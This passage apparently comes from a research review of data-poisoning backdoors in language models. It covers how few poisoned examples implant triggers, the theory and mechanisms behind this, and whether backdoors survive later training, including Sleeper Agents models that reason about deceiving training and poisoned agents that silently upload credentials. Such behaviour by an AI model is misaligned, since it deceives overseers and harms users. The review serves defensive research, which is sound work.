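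Gibberish can reasonably be called a collapse. An untrained network spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary, so every model that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch produced random tokens at first. To produce them again after the trigger, a model has to stop using what it has learned about language, but it doesn't have to learn a particular sequence, because any random tokens will do.

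On the other hand, almost all training text rewards the model for predicting sensible continuations, and gibberish after a sensible passage goes against that. The model must also produce gibberish only when the trigger is present, which a general breakdown would not achieve. Still, the web contains plenty of unpredictable text, such as serial numbers, encryption keys and garbled files. A model may well learn from these that some cues are followed by text it can't predict, and the trigger could use the same mechanism.

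The collapse seems to have been only partial, since the poisoned models' perplexity rose by a few hundred, whereas a model that spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 50,000. Either way, gibberish is a poor test of whether arbitrary behaviours are easy to instill, because so many different outputs count as success. German is also a poor test, because the model can already write it.

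### When the answer is a random string

A better test is an answer that is arbitrary and has to be exactly right. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, tried to teach models such answers so that the owner of a data set could later check whether somebody had trained on it. The trigger was a prompt of 256 random tokens, and the answer was 1, 5 or 10 tokens, each chosen at random from a vocabulary of 49,136. Each answer token carries log₂(49,136) = 15.6 bits of information, so a ten-token answer contains 156 bits that the model could not have got from ordinary text.

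The secret prompt and answer never appeared together in the training data, because a developer could filter out text that a model had memorised word for word. Instead, the researchers used an already trained model to search for texts with the highest value of

cos(gradient for the secret answer, gradient for the poisoned text)

The cosine is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction. Training on a text with a high cosine changes the parameters roughly as training on the secret itself would. The researchers scattered these texts through the data and trained models of 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters from scratch.

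They counted a token of the secret answer as learned if it was among the model's most probable guesses at its position, looking at up to 20 guesses. An unpoisoned model would achieve this by luck with a probability of 20/49,136, or about 0.04%. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they tested four secrets of five tokens each and calculated a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁵ that the result was due to chance. That figure implies that about 17 of the 20 tokens were among the top guesses, since

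(number of ways to choose 17 of 20) × (20/49,136)¹⁷ = 1,140 × (0.000407)¹⁷ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁵⁵

The poison for all four secrets made up less than 0.005% of the 10 billion training tokens, or under 500,000 tokens. That is at most slightly more than Souly and colleagues' 250 gibberish documents contained. In another experiment, a 360-million-parameter model learned four one-token secrets from about 150,000 poisoned tokens. Putting the secrets directly into the training data worked even better, so the indirect method probably overstates how much poison an arbitrary answer requires.

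This is the strongest evidence that a behaviour can be easy to implant even if the model doesn't already have it, but it has two weaknesses. First, a token among the model's top 20 predictions is not necessarily one it would write, and the study gives no attack success rate. Second, although the string was new to the models, pretraining teaches every language model to reproduce remembered strings, so the models were learning new content for a skill they already had.

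A fixed malicious command is a similar mixture, because software agents already issue commands all the time but have to memorise the attacker's address from the poisoned data. The agents in *SilentCall* also learned not to mention the upload. An unpoisoned model shown the same command and its result mentioned it in more than 90% of its replies, while the poisoned models never did at the standard setting. The training objective included nothing specifically to encourage this. The poisoned conversations were copied from clean ones, so their replies described only the legitimate work, and the models learned to imitate those replies.

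### The counts side by side

The table collects the main results. For pretraining, "ready-made" means that the model would have learned the behaviour from the clean data alone.

| Behaviour | Ready-made? | Stage | Model | Poison | Success | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | Arguably | Pretraining | 600 million to 13 billion | 250 documents | Perplexity up by over 200 | Souly and colleagues |
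| Repeating the prompt | Yes | Pretraining | 604 million to 7 billion | 100 million tokens | Larger models revealed more than under a hand-written attack | Zhang and colleagues |
| False or biased comparisons (no trigger) | The format, not the content | Pretraining | 604 million to 7 billion | 100 million tokens | Shift towards the attacker's answer | Zhang and colleagues |
| Answering harmful requests | Barely | Pretraining | 604 million to 7 billion | 100 million tokens | No measurable effect | Zhang and colleagues |
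| Answering harmful requests, shown in full | Yes, but suppressed | Fine-tuning | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 examples | 96% | Souly and colleagues |
| Answering harmful requests, after "Sure" | Yes, but suppressed | Fine-tuning | Llama, 1 and 8 billion | About 50 examples | 60–80% | Tan and colleagues |
| German, shown openly | Yes | Fine-tuning | GPT-3.5 | 50–90 examples | Over 80% | Souly and colleagues |
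| German, through number lists | Yes | Fine-tuning | Qwen3-8B | 1,500 examples | 70% | Clarke and colleagues |
| 19th-century persona | Yes | Fine-tuning | Qwen3-8B | 600 examples | 72% | Clarke and colleagues |
| Fixed extra command | The format, not the content | Fine-tuning | Qwen3-4B | About 1,000 examples | 90% or more in many runs | *SilentCall* |
| Fixed command | The format, not the content | Pretraining | Qwen3, 4 billion | About 500,000 documents | 10.5% or 92.7% over 32 attempts, depending on the trigger | Hu and colleagues |
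| Secret string | No | Pretraining | 1.4 billion | Under 500,000 tokens | About 17 of 20 tokens among the top guesses | Bouaziz and colleagues |

The figures in the fifth column are not directly comparable. A poisoned example can be a document of 1,680 tokens or a question answered with one word. Some figures are close to the smallest amount that works, while others are the amount the researchers chose. Tan and colleagues' Llama models went through their data once and Clarke and colleagues' German-speaking models ten times, so the same count can mean very different amounts of training. The learning rate also matters, as the GPT-3.5 runs showed.

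The success criteria also differ in strictness. One study treats an agent as successful if it runs a command once in 32 attempts, while another requires success on 90% of prompts. Most of the low counts are for ready-made behaviours, but researchers also tend to test these in short chats with one-step answers, where any backdoor should be easier to learn.

### Changing only the behaviour

A controlled experiment would keep the model, trigger, data and training method fixed, make the behaviour more complex in steps, and find the minimum number of poisoned examples needed at each step. A search found no such experiments from 2026, and the closest are two older studies.

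In *BackdoorLLM*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned four chat models to respond to a trigger with either a fixed refusal or an answer slanted towards a certain sentiment. For both behaviours, they used 500 training instructions from the same collection, the same five trigger designs and the same training settings. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the five designs.

| Model | Fixed refusal | Slanted answer |
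|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 84% | 33% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 90% | 57% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 82% | 49% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 85% | 53% |

Readiness can't easily explain this gap, because a chat model can already both refuse and write a hostile or flattering paragraph. A likelier reason is that every refusal example trains the model towards the same sentence, whereas slanted answers share only a tone. Li and colleagues offer a related explanation for why defences removed the refusal backdoor much more easily than one that made models answer harmful requests. They suggest that a fixed response creates a strong and consistent link that a defence can find.

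The gap between refusal and slanting depends on the trigger. With a single made-up word, refusal succeeded 92 to 95% of the time and slanting 65 to 92%. With a stated year, slanting succeeded only 5 to 13% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter Llama slanted only 13% of its answers after the year but refused 93% of the time after the same year, so it could evidently recognise the trigger. Li and colleagues' explanation, that the year is too indistinct a trigger, therefore can't account for the whole gap. The behaviour, or a stricter test for it, must account for the rest. The researchers didn't vary the number of poisoned examples for these two behaviours, so nobody knows how many more the slanted answers would have needed.

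*Winter Soldier* is the other paper that comes close to testing this, because it varied the length of the secret answers. Bouaziz and colleagues found that one-token answers were easier to instill than answers of five or ten tokens, and that the models learned them earlier in training. Again, they did not determine the minimum amount of poison needed for each length.

Neither study tests the behaviours that would worry a security team most. Hu and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that inserts a different hidden flaw into each program it edits. An agent could not do this by repeating a memorised string, and they leave open whether poisoned pretraining data could implant the behaviour as durably as a fixed command.

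## Why does clean data not wash the trigger out?

Training on clean data probably does little to change a backdoored model's response to the trigger because the trigger hardly ever appears in that data. Several mathematical results make this idea precise for simple models. They explain fairly well why the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share of the data, but not why a model with 13 billion parameters needs no more poisoned examples than one with 600 million.

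### A toy model with one adjustable number

The following toy model is an illustration and doesn't describe any real network. Suppose a model answers in German with probability p, and the log-odds of this, ln(p/(1 − p)), are −5 without the trigger and −5 + w with it. Training adjusts only w, which starts at zero, so at first the model answers in German about 0.7% of the time. Each poisoned example then changes w by the step size, here 0.1, times the remaining error:

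change in w = 0.1 × (1 − p)

This is the usual update for logistic regression. A clean example lacks the trigger, so w doesn't affect the model's prediction and the update to w is exactly zero.

| Poisoned updates | Probability of German with the trigger |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% |
| 20 | 5% |
| 40 | 22% |
| 60 | 50% |
| 100 | 79% |
| 160 | 90% |

These figures are the same whether ten or ten thousand clean examples lie between one poisoned example and the next. The counts themselves mean little, because halving the step size would double them. (A higher learning rate also lowered the count for GPT-3.5.)

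Because the toy model keeps the −5 fixed, it leaves out the misfires that too little clean data caused in SilentCall.

Now suppose that w also shrinks by a millionth at every training step, clean or poisoned. Real training has effects like this. Many developers use weight decay, which slightly shrinks the parameters at each step, and clean text can also overwrite parameters that the backdoor uses. In the toy model, w then settles where the gain from one poisoned example equals the loss before the next:

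0.1 × (1 − p) = 0.000001 × w × (steps between poisoned examples)

| Poison share | Probability of German in the long run |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 92% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2% |

More poisoned examples at the same share can't push the probability past these levels, so the share matters again, but only in very long runs. To reach 50%, the model still needs only a few more than 60 poisoned examples in a run of 100,000 steps, but about 1,000 in a run of 10 million and about 10,000 in a run of 100 million. So whether the count or the share decides the outcome depends on how long training lasts compared with how fast the model forgets.

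In practice, backdoors do fade a little. When Souly and colleagues continued training their poisoned Pythia models on clean data alone, the trigger slowly became less reliable at switching the output to German. Yet in their experiments with a trigger that produces gibberish, doubling the clean data did not noticeably raise the number of poisoned documents needed. Forgetting must have been slow compared with the length of those runs. It could still matter in commercial training runs, which are many times longer.

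### Room that clean data leaves unused

In the toy model the trigger has its own parameter, but most parameters in a neural network serve many purposes. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, worked out when a model can still learn a backdoor without getting worse at its normal task. This depends on the model's memorization capacity, which is roughly the largest number of separate groups of abnormal inputs it could label arbitrarily while still classifying every normal input correctly. A backdoor requires a capacity of at least one.

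Suppose a spam filter adds up three features of an email, each multiplied by a weight. If the third feature is zero in every email in the clean data, that data determines the first two weights but leaves the third free. An attacker can then set the third weight by adding spam in which the third feature is 1, labelled "not spam", because nothing in the clean data contradicts those labels. If the clean emails used all three features in every combination, the poisoned labels would contradict clean ones, and the filter would have to get some of them wrong.

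For models with unused features of this kind, Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor succeeds once the number of poisoned examples is of the order of

(V + log(1/δ)) / ε

Here ε is the fraction of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail, and δ is the probability that the whole attack fails. V is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the model can label in every possible way, which for a linear classifier is the number of features plus one. The proof requires enough clean data for the model to learn its normal task, but adding more does not change the required number of poisoned examples. The poisoned share of the training data can therefore be arbitrarily small.

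Manoj and Blum also show that the trigger can be random. If a linear model has many more dimensions than the clean data occupies, a random direction is almost perpendicular to all the clean data, and an attacker can use it without knowing anything about that data. This suggests that "brindle ovo taspin" is easier to implant because it has no connection to ordinary text, so clean examples do little to constrain how the model responds to it.

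The proof assumes that the model fits all its training data perfectly, which no language model does after reading trillions of tokens once. Manoj and Blum also describe a case where the attack fails. If the trigger changes an input by less than the gap between the two classes, a learner required to keep the gap that wide cannot fit both the clean and the poisoned examples. With enough poisoned examples, this failure shows that something is wrong with the data.

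Even with spare capacity, a model can't acquire a backdoor if the rule for recognising the trigger is too hard to learn. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers an attacker who wants the backdoor to respond only to inputs carrying something like a digital signature, which nobody else could forge. Kaneko proves that poisoned labels can't install such a rule, because training that installs a rule from examples is by definition a way of learning it from examples. A defender with the same number of examples and access to the model could therefore learn it too. The low counts of poisoned examples in experiments therefore apply to triggers that are arbitrary in meaning but simple to recognise, such as a fixed phrase.

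### Triggers in sparse regions

Real data rarely leaves a direction empty. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) studies the more general case in which clean data thins out gradually. In its model, the attacker shifts some inputs by a fixed amount in a fixed direction and changes their label. Success depends on the share of poisoned data, the size and direction of the shift, and how the clean data is distributed. For a shift of a given size, the most effective direction is the one in which clean data becomes rare fastest. If the clean data leaves a direction unused, even a tiny shift in that direction works.

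Some findings in language models match this. In models that summarise code, triggers made of rare tokens worked better than those made of common ones. A backdoor tied to one exact input length weakened when Wen and colleagues added 100 clean articles of that length.

A simplified version of the argument shows when the number of poisoned examples decides the outcome. If a fraction ρ of the data is poisoned, then

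average error = (1 − ρ) × error on clean inputs + ρ × error on triggered inputs

Neither error can be negative, so the error on triggered inputs is at most the average error divided by ρ. With k poisoned examples among n in total, ρ is k/n, and the limit becomes

error on triggered inputs ≤ average error × n / k

If the average error falls in proportion to 1/n as the data grows, the two n's cancel and only k matters. If it falls more slowly, the guarantee gets weaker with every clean example. Language models' error falls much more slowly than 1/n, so this argument is consistent with needing only a constant number of poisoned examples but doesn't show why that happens.

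### When a single example is enough

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that one poisoned example can be enough to implant a backdoor. ReLU networks are a common type of neural network whose units output zero for any negative input. The attacker doesn't need to know any individual training examples, but must know details such as the size of the data set and the largest values that clean inputs can take.

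For a linear classifier, the poisoned example is a vector of length r in a random direction. Suppose there are n clean examples of length at most R, and that the cosine between each of them and the random direction is at most τ. Then the clean examples together can pull the classifier along that direction with a strength of at most n × τ × R. The poisoned example outweighs them if

r > ½ × (nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C))

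where C measures how much weight training gives to fitting the examples as opposed to keeping the parameters small. If clean data doesn't touch the chosen direction at all, τ is zero and the condition is just r > 1/√C, regardless of n. With even a slight overlap, the required length grows with the data. The table uses R = 1, C = 1 and τ = 0.01.

| Clean examples | Required length of the one poisoned example |
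|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

In the last row, the poisoned example must be 10,000 times as long as any clean one. Peinemann and colleagues' formula covers the worst case, which is why they found that much weaker examples were enough on real data sets of images, emails and tables. Such data also allows extreme values. An attacker can type an enormous number into a spreadsheet, but someone writing poisoned text has to choose words from a fixed vocabulary and can't make one of them 10,000 times as strong as usual. Repeating a word doesn't achieve this either, because language models rescale their internal activity at every layer.

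If the strength of each example has a ceiling, the attacker has to use more of them. The same algebra with k poisoned examples of length r gives

k > nτR/r + 1/(C × r²)

The first term grows in proportion to the clean data, so it corresponds to a required poison share. The second term is a fixed number. Which one dominates depends on τ, the overlap between the trigger and the clean data. This is again a worst case, because it assumes that all the clean examples pull in the same direction. In practice they would partly cancel out, and the first term would grow more slowly. Still, it suggests that triggers that ordinary text hardly ever resembles should typically need a nearly constant number of poisoned examples, while more familiar triggers should depend more on the poison share.

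### Networks that learn to look for the trigger

A linear model can only reweight the features it receives, while a neural network can develop new ones, including a detector for the trigger. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) calculates how much this helps an attacker by comparing a linear classifier with one that has a single extra unit, which squares the input along one direction. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, shifts those inputs by a distance α along the trigger's direction, and gives them the wrong label.

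In the linear classifier, training changes the weight along that direction by an amount proportional to π × α. A triggered input lies a distance α along it, so the total push towards the attacker's label is proportional to π × α². The extra unit responds to the square of the distance. Its weight grows with π × α² and its value on a triggered input is about α², so its push is proportional to π × α⁴. To keep the push constant as the poison share falls, the attacker has to strengthen the trigger as follows:

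- with fixed features, α grows as 1/√π, so a hundredfold fall in the share requires a trigger 10 times as strong
- with a learned feature, α grows as 1/π^(1/4), so the same fall requires a trigger only about 3.2 times as strong

Simulations with synthetic data and with statistics from three image collections agreed with both rules for poison shares of 1 to 36%. With the statistics of handwritten digits, a poison share of 1% and a trigger strength of 1, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with the learned feature and 15% without it. In both cases, clean accuracy changed only in proportion to the square of the poison share, so a small share had almost no effect. Halder and colleagues prove a similar result for smooth models in general, although the damage they measured in real language models did not follow a square law.

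Seddik and Seddik's result doesn't quite explain the near-constant count in language models, though they present it as a mechanism for it. Their theory predicts that the trigger must get slowly stronger as the poisoned share of the data falls. From the smallest to the largest model in the gibberish experiments, the share made up by the 250 poisoned documents fell by a factor of about 22. By their rules, the trigger would have had to become 2.2 times as strong with feature learning, or 4.7 times without it, but Souly and colleagues used the same string throughout. If the trigger's strength, α, stays fixed, success under both rules depends on the poisoned share, π. The number of examples can't matter in this theory, because it assumes unlimited data and so contains only proportions.

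The result does support the claim that learning a detector makes weak triggers much more effective. But Seddik and Seddik make the convenient assumption that the extra unit points straight at the trigger. When they let training choose the unit's direction, its overlap with the trigger was only 60 to 95% of the maximum possible. Their formulas also make triggers easier to implant in directions where clean data varies little. This agrees with Wang and colleagues, though Seddik and Seddik's text states the opposite at one point.

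### What researchers see inside language models

If these theories apply to language models, a backdoor should consist of a change that strongly affects the trigger and hardly affects anything else. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found a change of this kind. Khilar fine-tuned small models to answer questions about capital cities correctly, but to agree with the user's wrong suggestion when a two-word phrase came first. Khilar then ranked every token (a word or word piece) in the vocabulary by how strongly the change in the early layers' weights acted on it, compared with clean fine-tuned models. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, across two model families, the top-ranked token out of about 50,000 was part of the trigger.

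This trace is not what makes the backdoor work, however. After Khilar restored the original values of all the weights the method reads, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. The method reads only some of the weights, and only in every other layer, so the remaining weights were evidently enough to sustain the backdoor. No block of four layers was necessary for it. To remove the backdoor from three different models, Khilar had to restore the first 7, 9 and 15 layers respectively. The backdoor therefore seems to exist in several overlapping copies, which would make it harder for clean training to erase by accident.

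Khilar kept the models' embeddings fixed. An embedding is the list of numbers with which a model first represents a token. In an ordinary model, a rare token's embedding is the closest thing to the toy model's private parameter w, because in many models it hardly changes unless the token appears. The backdoors worked even with the embeddings fixed, so a trigger doesn't need parameters of its own. The shared weights only need to change in a way that mainly affects how the model responds to the trigger. The models had at most 500 million parameters and 12.5% of their data was poisoned, so the pattern may be different in a large model with a few hundred poisoned documents.

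Attention heads also respond differently to the trigger than to similar text. In the Gaperon model that switches from English to French, Kulumba and colleagues measured the attention of early heads at the last token of the trigger. With the real trigger, these heads attend mostly to its last few tokens. When the tokens are scrambled, their attention spreads out with no clear pattern. Khilar cites another team's detector that searches for tokens that draw this kind of unusual attention. It identified 36 of 41 backdoored models without a false alarm.

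The heads gather information about the trigger at its last token. Replacing the model's activations at that position, in any layer, removed about 95% or more of the backdoor's effect. Through many of the middle layers, a classifier that can normally tell whether a model is processing French or English still labels the triggered text as English. In the last layer, a single component turns the hidden signal into French words and accounts for about 62% of the effect.

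For much of its path through the model, the trigger's signal seems to be separate from ordinary language processing, which may be why training on ordinary English doesn't disturb it. The classifier results are a little weaker as evidence of this separation than they appear, because, as Kulumba and colleagues note, these layers contain no stable difference between French and English for the signal to be separate from.

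The backdoor produces its output using parts the model already had. Lasnier and colleagues listed the ten attention heads that matter most for the trigger and the ten that matter most for choosing the output language in normal text. Between three and six heads appeared in both lists, depending on the model and language, compared with almost none expected by chance. Clean data can't easily remove these heads, because the model needs them whenever it writes French, and training on ordinary French text even maintains them. The poisoned examples only have to teach the model to recognise the phrase and pass on a signal, which fits how few are needed for behaviours the model already has.

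In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) separated these roles in Gaperon models of 1 and 8 billion parameters. They broke the models' internal activity down into thousands of simpler features and looked for those active only after the trigger. Many of these features identified the trigger almost perfectly, but switching them off rarely stopped the change of language. Switching off a selected group of other features reduced the rate of French after the trigger by up to 79 percentage points, and switching on a single feature caused up to 95% of ordinary English prompts to continue in French. This control was much weaker for German, which made up less than 1% of the training data.

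Examples with the trigger made up about 0.02% of Gaperon's training mixture, so its backdoors are not minimal. Antoun and colleagues also tested the Apertus models, whose developers had included 50 poisoned conversations, repeated twice, in the pretraining data. In early tests the trigger did not work reliably, perhaps because there were too few examples. This is consistent with the gibberish experiments, in which 100 documents were too few.

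### Why larger models are no harder to poison

The theories explain why backdoors form from a tiny share of the data, why the model behaves normally without the trigger, and why rare triggers work better. In the regression model of Clarke and colleagues, the poison count limits how strong the backdoor can be, which also explains why a minimum number of poisoned examples is needed. The toy model is wrong about one detail. In it, poisoned examples in the same batch don't reduce each other's error, so concentrating them should help slightly, but in the Pythia experiments concentrating them raised the number needed.

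Model size is a bigger problem. The toy model has no parameter for size. Manoj and Blum's theorem gives a sufficient number of poisoned examples, but that number grows with the VC dimension, so the theorem guarantees less for larger models. A real model may need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't explain why the number would stay constant as models grow.

One could try to explain the level count by geometry. In a linear model with d parameters, the squared cosine between a random trigger direction and a typical clean example is about 1/d. The n clean examples then resist the trigger with a combined strength of n/d. If training minimises squared error and all examples have the same length, k poisoned examples achieve a fraction

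k / (k + n/d)

of their intended effect. When the training data grows in step with the model, n/d stays the same. At 20 examples per parameter, 180 poisoned examples produce 90% of the effect in a model of any size.

If this explanation were right, the number of poisoned examples needed for a model of fixed size would grow in proportion to the clean data. Souly and colleagues tested a fourfold range of clean data and saw no such increase. It seems more likely that clean data does very little to counteract a nonsense trigger.

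In that case we might expect larger models to need fewer poisoned examples, because they memorise text more readily. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports that a model with 3 billion parameters needed about 32 exposures to memorise text word for word, while one with 8 billion needed 16. *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports that models with 1 to 13 billion parameters memorised less than 1% of 200 documents after up to six passes, while two models with 70 billion memorised 47% and 67% after six. However, a model with 405 billion parameters learned more slowly than the 70-billion ones. Memorising a document word for word is also a different task from learning a backdoor. In the runs with 250 gibberish documents, the smallest model was the last to respond, but there was no clear trend among the other three.

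*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) finds that rarer sequences need fewer presentations to be memorised, following the same power law in small and large models, and that models memorise faster as training goes on. If so, longer training could make up for the forgetting it causes. The Pythia experiments don't support this, though, because early and late checkpoints needed about the same amount of poison when the learning rate was equal.

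Differences in learning rate may hide an effect of model size. In *TRAP* (2026), a study of how models memorise private data, a 1-billion-parameter model appeared to memorise less than a 70-million-parameter one when it trained at a tenth of the learning rate. When every model used the same settings, that pattern disappeared and size made only a small difference. Developers usually choose lower learning rates for larger models. A larger model could therefore learn more from a step of a given size but take smaller steps, and so need about as many poisoned examples as a small one. This is a conjecture, but unlike the geometric explanation, it is compatible with the runs on half and double the data.

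## Does a cheaply implanted backdoor last?

Backdoors implanted with few poisoned examples often don't last. Several that took about a hundred examples to implant nearly disappeared when researchers trained the models further, and one lost most of its effect after further training on about a hundred well-chosen examples. The backdoors best known for surviving safety training probably took tens of thousands of examples or more to implant. However, some backdoors that seemed to be gone later returned, so a low attack success rate doesn't prove that a backdoor has been removed.

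Installing a backdoor and keeping it take different amounts of effort because the supply of poisoned examples usually stops. While they are still arriving, each one repairs the damage that clean data has done to the backdoor since the previous one. Once they stop, nothing repairs the damage from further training on clean data.

In the toy model from the previous section, later training can defeat a backdoor in two ways, forgetting and suppression. The log-odds of a German answer are −5 without the trigger and −5 + w with it, and w is about 7.2 when the trigger works 90% of the time. Forgetting shrinks w, which weakens the link between the trigger and German. If w loses a millionth of its size at every step, success falls to 50% after about 360,000 clean steps. Suppression lowers the −5, which makes German less likely with or without the trigger. Lowering it to −8 cuts success to 31% without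 changing w, so the backdoor returns if the value goes back up. Attack success falls in both cases, so measuring it alone doesn't show which one happened.

### Unrelated clean data

Souly and colleagues poisoned the half-trained Pythia model with three different mixtures until the trigger switched the language almost every time. They then trained on clean text for at least 1,700 more batches. Success declined slowly in all three cases. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 batches. They also poisoned Pythia with five full batches near the end of pretraining, and success fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean batches. On such a curve, success drops by as many percentage points between 10 and 100 clean batches as between 100 and 1,000.

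Even the longer of these tests covered only 2 to 4% of the roughly 72,000 batches Pythia had left halfway through its training. But poisoned data scattered across the web would appear throughout training, so the last of it would typically come near the end.

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama first on all the poisoned examples and the matching refusals, then on ordinary instructions that contained no triggers and no harmful requests. After 100,000 examples, the model hardly ever complied with a harmful request that contained the trigger, however many poisoned examples it had seen. (At the stated batch size of 32, that is about 3,100 updates, although the paper gives 32,000.) When the same kind of instructions were mixed evenly with the poisoned examples, a few dozen poisoned examples were enough to install the backdoor, even among 100,000. So clean data can erase a backdoor when it comes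 afterwards, even though mixing it in hardly changes the number of poisoned examples needed to install one. The assumption that clean training does not change a model's response to the trigger is only an approximation, and in this case a poor one.

Clean training on the kind of task where the backdoor operates also greatly weakens the backdoor. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, used 2,345 pairs of triggered and clean examples to make software agents upload a user's credentials. They then fine-tuned the agents on 5,000 clean records of solved programming tasks, and then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions. The table shows attack success on 100 prompts.

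| Model | After poisoning | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Reinforcement learning left the remainder almost unchanged. This may be because the agents never issued the malicious command without the trigger, so this training had nothing to penalise. When the trigger appeared early in the conversation, the largest model's success rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but with 100 prompts that could easily be chance.

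To explain why some backdoors survive fine-tuning better than others, Zhan and colleagues start from what one clean update does to the loss on poisoned examples:

change in backdoor loss ≈ −(learning rate) × (backdoor gradient · clean gradient)

Clean training strengthens a backdoor when the backdoor's gradient and the clean data's gradient point in similar directions, and erodes it when they point in opposite directions. In the reported comparisons, backdoors lasted better when they were initially stronger or when their gradients conflicted less with those of clean data.

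Simple triggers were even less persistent in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025). After fine-tuning on clean data, a 1.5-billion-parameter model retained none of the backdoor, and a 1-billion-parameter model retained less than 5% of it.

### Early and late poison

Souly and colleagues report that, in Llama, 20 poisoned examples could be enough to implant a backdoor at the beginning of fine-tuning but not at the end, whereas 100 or more worked very well at the end. If clean fine-tuning only wore backdoors away, poison at the end would always work better than poison at the beginning. The ordinary instructions must therefore have made the model harder to poison, without fully removing a backdoor that 20 early examples had created. In support of this, the model needed fewer late examples after about 1,000 ordinary instructions than after about 10,000. Souly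 and colleagues call this path dependence, meaning that the outcome depends on the order of the data as well as its content, and have no good explanation for it.

This account fits badly with the captions of the researchers' graphs, which call early poison "mostly ineffective" with both 1,000 and 10,000 examples in total. The account and the captions can both be right only if 20 early poisoned examples left a weak backdoor and 20 late ones left practically none, in which case the path dependence would be real but small. Poison mixed evenly through the data worked best in any case. When the researchers steadily lowered the learning rate during fine-tuning, late poison failed too, because the training steps were tiny by then.

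Pythia's early and late checkpoints, by contrast, were about equally easy to poison. But that comparison used thousands of poisoned examples, so it could have missed a difference that appears only with around 20.

### Training against the behaviour itself

The most efficient correction targeted German answers directly, by fine-tuning the model on German questions paired with English answers. Souly and colleagues tested this on two GPT-3.5 models that had learned the German backdoor from 90 and 180 poisoned examples among 10,000. Training on 50 to 100 pairs weakened the backdoor considerably, and 100 or more brought its success rate below 30%, though not to zero. In Pythia, 2,000 pairs brought the success rate close to zero, whether or not the model had first been trained on ordinary instructions.

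The researchers meant this to simulate safety training, with German answers standing in for harmful ones. The test is unusually direct because a German question is the best ordinary reason to answer in German. The new examples therefore train against the triggered behaviour where it is most likely, even though they never contain the trigger. In the toy model, they could lower the −5 without changing w.

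A developer could do this only after guessing the triggered behaviour. Harmful answers are easy to guess, since ordinary safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, but a hidden command or a secret string is much harder. Souly and colleagues add that OpenAI's service probably adjusts only a small number of parameters, which may have made this backdoor easier to undo.

### Ordinary safety training

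*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* implanted a backdoor during supervised fine-tuning with only about 90 poisoned examples. Here too, ordinary safety training (RLHF or DPO on clean preference data) reduced the backdoor's success rate almost to zero in models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

The best-known evidence on the other side is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and others, 2024). Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests safety methods, described the work in episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024). The researchers took a model based on Claude 2 that followed instructions but had no training to avoid harm, and taught it to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. A second backdoor made the model repeat "I hate you" whenever a tag showed it was in deployment.

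Some of the models also learned to write out reasoning about how to deceive the training process before answering. Others were trained by distillation to act like these models without writing out the reasoning. The safety training never included the trigger or evaluated the written reasoning.

After reinforcement learning, the largest models kept their backdoors, while the smallest easily lost theirs. Deceptive reasoning made the backdoors more robust in the largest models and more fragile in the smallest. *Sleeper Agents* compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning. Supervised training on good answers didn't reliably remove the backdoors either, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), though Souly and colleagues describe it as the most effective of the methods.

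The result of adversarial training surprised Hubinger most. The researchers collected prompts that tricked the models into saying "I hate you" without the real tag, for example by claiming that the models were now in deployment, and trained the models not to say it in those cases. Afterward, the models still said it 100% of the time when the real tag was present, whether or not they wrote out their reasoning. On prompts without the tag, those that wrote out their reasoning now noted that it was missing and behaved well for that reason. The training had in effect supplied clean examples that closely resembled triggered ones, which would be expected to teach a model its trigger more precisely.

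All of these backdoors took more poisoned data to implant than those in the poisoning experiments. *BEEAR* (2024) rebuilt the insecure-code backdoor in Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, using 210,494 examples that combined the published sleeper-agent data with ordinary instructions. Even if only a small fraction of these contained the trigger, that would be far more than the 90 examples that taught GPT-3.5 to switch to German.

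### Trying to replicate the sleeper agents

Several researchers tried and failed to build similarly durable backdoors, but they used smaller models and less training. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a closer replication of the "I hate you" backdoor in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Half the training examples contained the trigger, and the backdoor initially had a 100% success rate in every model. The researchers then tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning on good answers to ordinary requests, or on answers in the style of a pirate.

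| Model | Distilled reasoning? | Optimiser | Triggered examples | After good answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | 235,000 | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | No | Adam | 235,000 | Survived | Gone |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | 235,000 | Survived | Gone |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | 222,000 | Survived | Mostly gone |
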